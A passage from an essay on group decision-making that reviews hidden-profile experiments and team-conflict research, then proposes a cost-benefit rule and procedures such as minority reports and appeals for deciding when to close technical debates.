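Members of technical groups often know different things. One person knows the hardware, another has read the attack papers, and the right decision is obvious only to someone who knows both. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used one in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) to test whether disagreement helps a group find the right answer.

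In one experiment, 135 groups of three students were asked to choose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C was the strongest, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the other three candidates each had four good and six bad. But most students saw only part of this information. For each weaker candidate, they read all four good points but only two of the bad ones. For C, they read only three good points and all three bad ones. In a pretest, only 11% of people chose C from this partial information.

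The students chose individually, and the researchers then formed groups according to those choices.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

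Surprisingly, groups were more likely to find the right answer when members disagreed, even if all of them were wrong at the start (second row). Disagreement made them talk longer (26 minutes on average instead of 15) and mention more of what they knew (71% of the facts instead of 54%). One group in which everyone agreed exchanged names and stopped, without mentioning any facts about the candidates. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three wanted different candidates.

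This is a problem for anyone who wants to filter out mistaken objections, because a moderator who removed only wrong opinions would turn groups in the second row into groups in the first. But even a correct dissenter failed to persuade 38% of groups, though the discussion was friendly and nobody's career was at stake.

The result for groups in which nobody was right is less certain than the others, because it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The original hidden-profile experiment, in 1985, found no benefit from conflict, as 12% of divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of united ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that their design was a better test, but they couldn't assign people entirely at random because they had no control over who preferred C.

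The extra discussion was worthwhile. Disagreement added about 11 minutes to each group's discussion, or 32 minutes of people's time across its three members, and raised the chance of a correct decision by 19 percentage points even when nobody began with the right answer. That is just under three hours of people's time for each additional correct decision. However, the students had a problem with a known solution and could go home after an hour and a half, advantages that Hammer and the OAuth group lacked.

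### What conflict does to a team

Studies of lasting teams are less encouraging. In *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), de Wit, Greer and Jehn pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups. They separated task conflict (disagreement about the work itself) from relationship conflict (personal friction) and process conflict (disagreement about how to organise the work and who does what). Group performance correlated negatively with relationship conflict (−0.16) and process conflict (−0.15), but had almost no correlation with task conflict (−0.01).

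These effects are modest. A correlation of −0.16 means that a team with more friction than most has about a 45% chance of performing better than most, instead of 50%. The correlation for task conflict was more favourable than average where task conflict wasn't closely tied to relationship conflict, in teams of top managers, and in studies that measured financial results or decision quality instead of overall performance. A minority technical objection is task conflict almost by definition, so these are the conditions where one should expect it to help.

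Task conflict can turn into other kinds of conflict. Bernstein's dispute with the IETF began as task conflict over ML-KEM, but much of it soon became conflict about process and relationships, the two types associated with worse performance.

More cohesive teams tend to perform better. Psychologists define cohesion as liking for the other members, commitment to the task and pride in the group, which differs a little from the sense used so far. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Beal, Cohen and colleagues found that cohesion correlated at about 0.30 with what team members did and 0.17 with the results they achieved. The link was stronger in teams whose members depended heavily on each other's work, so people writing a single specification together may lose more from a feud than people who maintain separate parts of a program.

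Success may also make teams cohesive, and failing teams have more to quarrel about. Mathieu and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies that measured both cohesion and performance over time and found that each influenced the other. In their own study of 57 student teams, cohesion affected performance more than the reverse. This is decent evidence that cohesion is worth protecting, but none of the researchers checked whether members of cohesive teams had talked each other into a mistake.

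### When to keep arguing

A group that is tired of an objection has to decide whether to spend another round of debate on it. Another round is worthwhile if

q × g × L > C

where q is the chance that the objection is right, g is the chance that one more round would persuade the group if it is, L is the loss avoided by correcting the error now, and C is the cost of the round, including delay and any members who quit in exasperation. The loss can be broken down further:

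L = d × t + r

where d is the damage the error does each month, t is the number of months before events reveal it, and r is the extra cost of reversing the decision at that point.

| Condition | What changes | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are costly or irreversible | d or r is high | More debate |
| Feedback is slow | t is high | More debate |
| Members share training or funding | q is higher than the vote suggests | More debate |
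| The decision is cheap to reverse | r is low | Closing |
| The arguments are repeating | g is close to zero | Closing |
| Volunteers are exhausted | C is high | Closing |

Suppose an objection has a 5% chance of being right, another round of discussion has a 20% chance of persuading the group if it is, and the round takes 40 hours of work. The round then has a 1% chance of preventing an error, so it is justified only if the error would do harm equivalent to more than 4,000 hours of work. A flaw in a protocol built into millions of devices would easily exceed that threshold, but a poor default setting that the next release can change would fall far below it. By the fifth round, when everyone has heard all the arguments and the chance of persuading the group has dropped to 1%, the threshold would be 80,000 hours.

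The chance that a dissenter is right, q, depends heavily on how independent the majority is. In Condorcet's model, one dissenter against ten independent colleagues is right about 2.5% of the time, but one against ten who all copied the same person is right half the time. The possible error therefore has to be twenty times as large in the first case to make hearing the dissenter worthwhile. AI safety researchers often share donors and forums, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be, and their critics deserve somewhat more patience than a head count would justify.

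An objector can abuse this formula by saying that a decision might end the world, which makes L as large as they like, and then the debate may never close. A chair can reasonably ask them what observation would show whether the objection is right, and spend the next round getting it. Delay can also be the dangerous choice. Some of the engineers who wanted pure ML-KEM worried that equipment would otherwise miss the 2030 deadlines, and that risk belongs in C.

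Low values of g are ambiguous too. An argument may make no progress because the group has answered it, or because the same few people keep refusing to read it. In the second case, raising it with them again is pointless, but showing it to someone new might help a lot.

### Closing a debate without losing the objection

ISO committees must answer every comment in writing, and applying the same rule to objections deals with several of these problems. It lets later readers see the evidence, which people in a cascade can't do, and it lets a chair distinguish a repeated argument from an unanswered one. A little experimental evidence supports putting the information in writing. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people were more likely to identify the best option in a hidden profile if they listed and organised all the information about each option.

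The main drawback is the time needed to answer objections. If 30 people each spend ten minutes writing one, and Habryka's guess that an answer takes five times as long is right, answering them all separately would take 25 hours. But if the 30 messages contain only six different points, a chair who groups them can answer them all in five hours. The rule should therefore require one answer per argument, not one per message.

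A published minority report lets dissenters state their case in their own words next to the decision. I know of no trial that measures whether this improves decisions, but there is reason to expect some benefit. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. She also describes a firm that writes a long memo against its own decision before acting on it. Her experiments suggest that a memo by someone who really opposes the decision would work better.

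A minority report preserves an argument but doesn't produce data. In Zollman's example, the four researchers could have published a good minority report on the new treatment and still never tested it again. A minority report is more useful if it names a test, someone willing to run it, and a result that would reopen the question.

Time limits protect volunteers and stop the most stubborn person from winning by outlasting everyone else. They also favour anyone who benefits from inaction, since they can wait for time to run out. In the pilot experiment, the groups that most needed more discussion finished early because everyone agreed, so no deadline would have helped them. A group with real disagreements needs the time more, so a limit makes most sense if new evidence can reopen the decision later. Otherwise, a sound objection is lost if its proof arrives after the deadline.

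An appeal offers more protection when the person hearing it judges independently of the person who made the first decision. Suppose a chair wrongly rejects 30% of correct objections. If those objections are appealed to someone who errs just as often but independently, that person will wrongly reject 30% of them, so only 9% of correct objections will be rejected twice. If the second person defers to the chair, the figure stays at 30%. Sending Bernstein's appeal back to Wouters therefore offered much less protection than the rules suggest.

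A second hearing also creates another chance to accept mistaken objections. Suppose a group receives 100 objections, ten of them correct, and each reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the mistaken ones. After one ruling, the group has lost three correct objections and accepted nine mistaken ones. If everyone who lost then appeals to an independent reviewer, the group recovers about two correct objections, but it accepts eight more mistaken ones and has to hear 84 appeals. That could be worthwhile for an encryption standard but absurd for comments on a blog post. A standards body can reduce the work by having the reviewer decide only whether anyone has answered the objector's stated reason, and send the matter back if nobody has.
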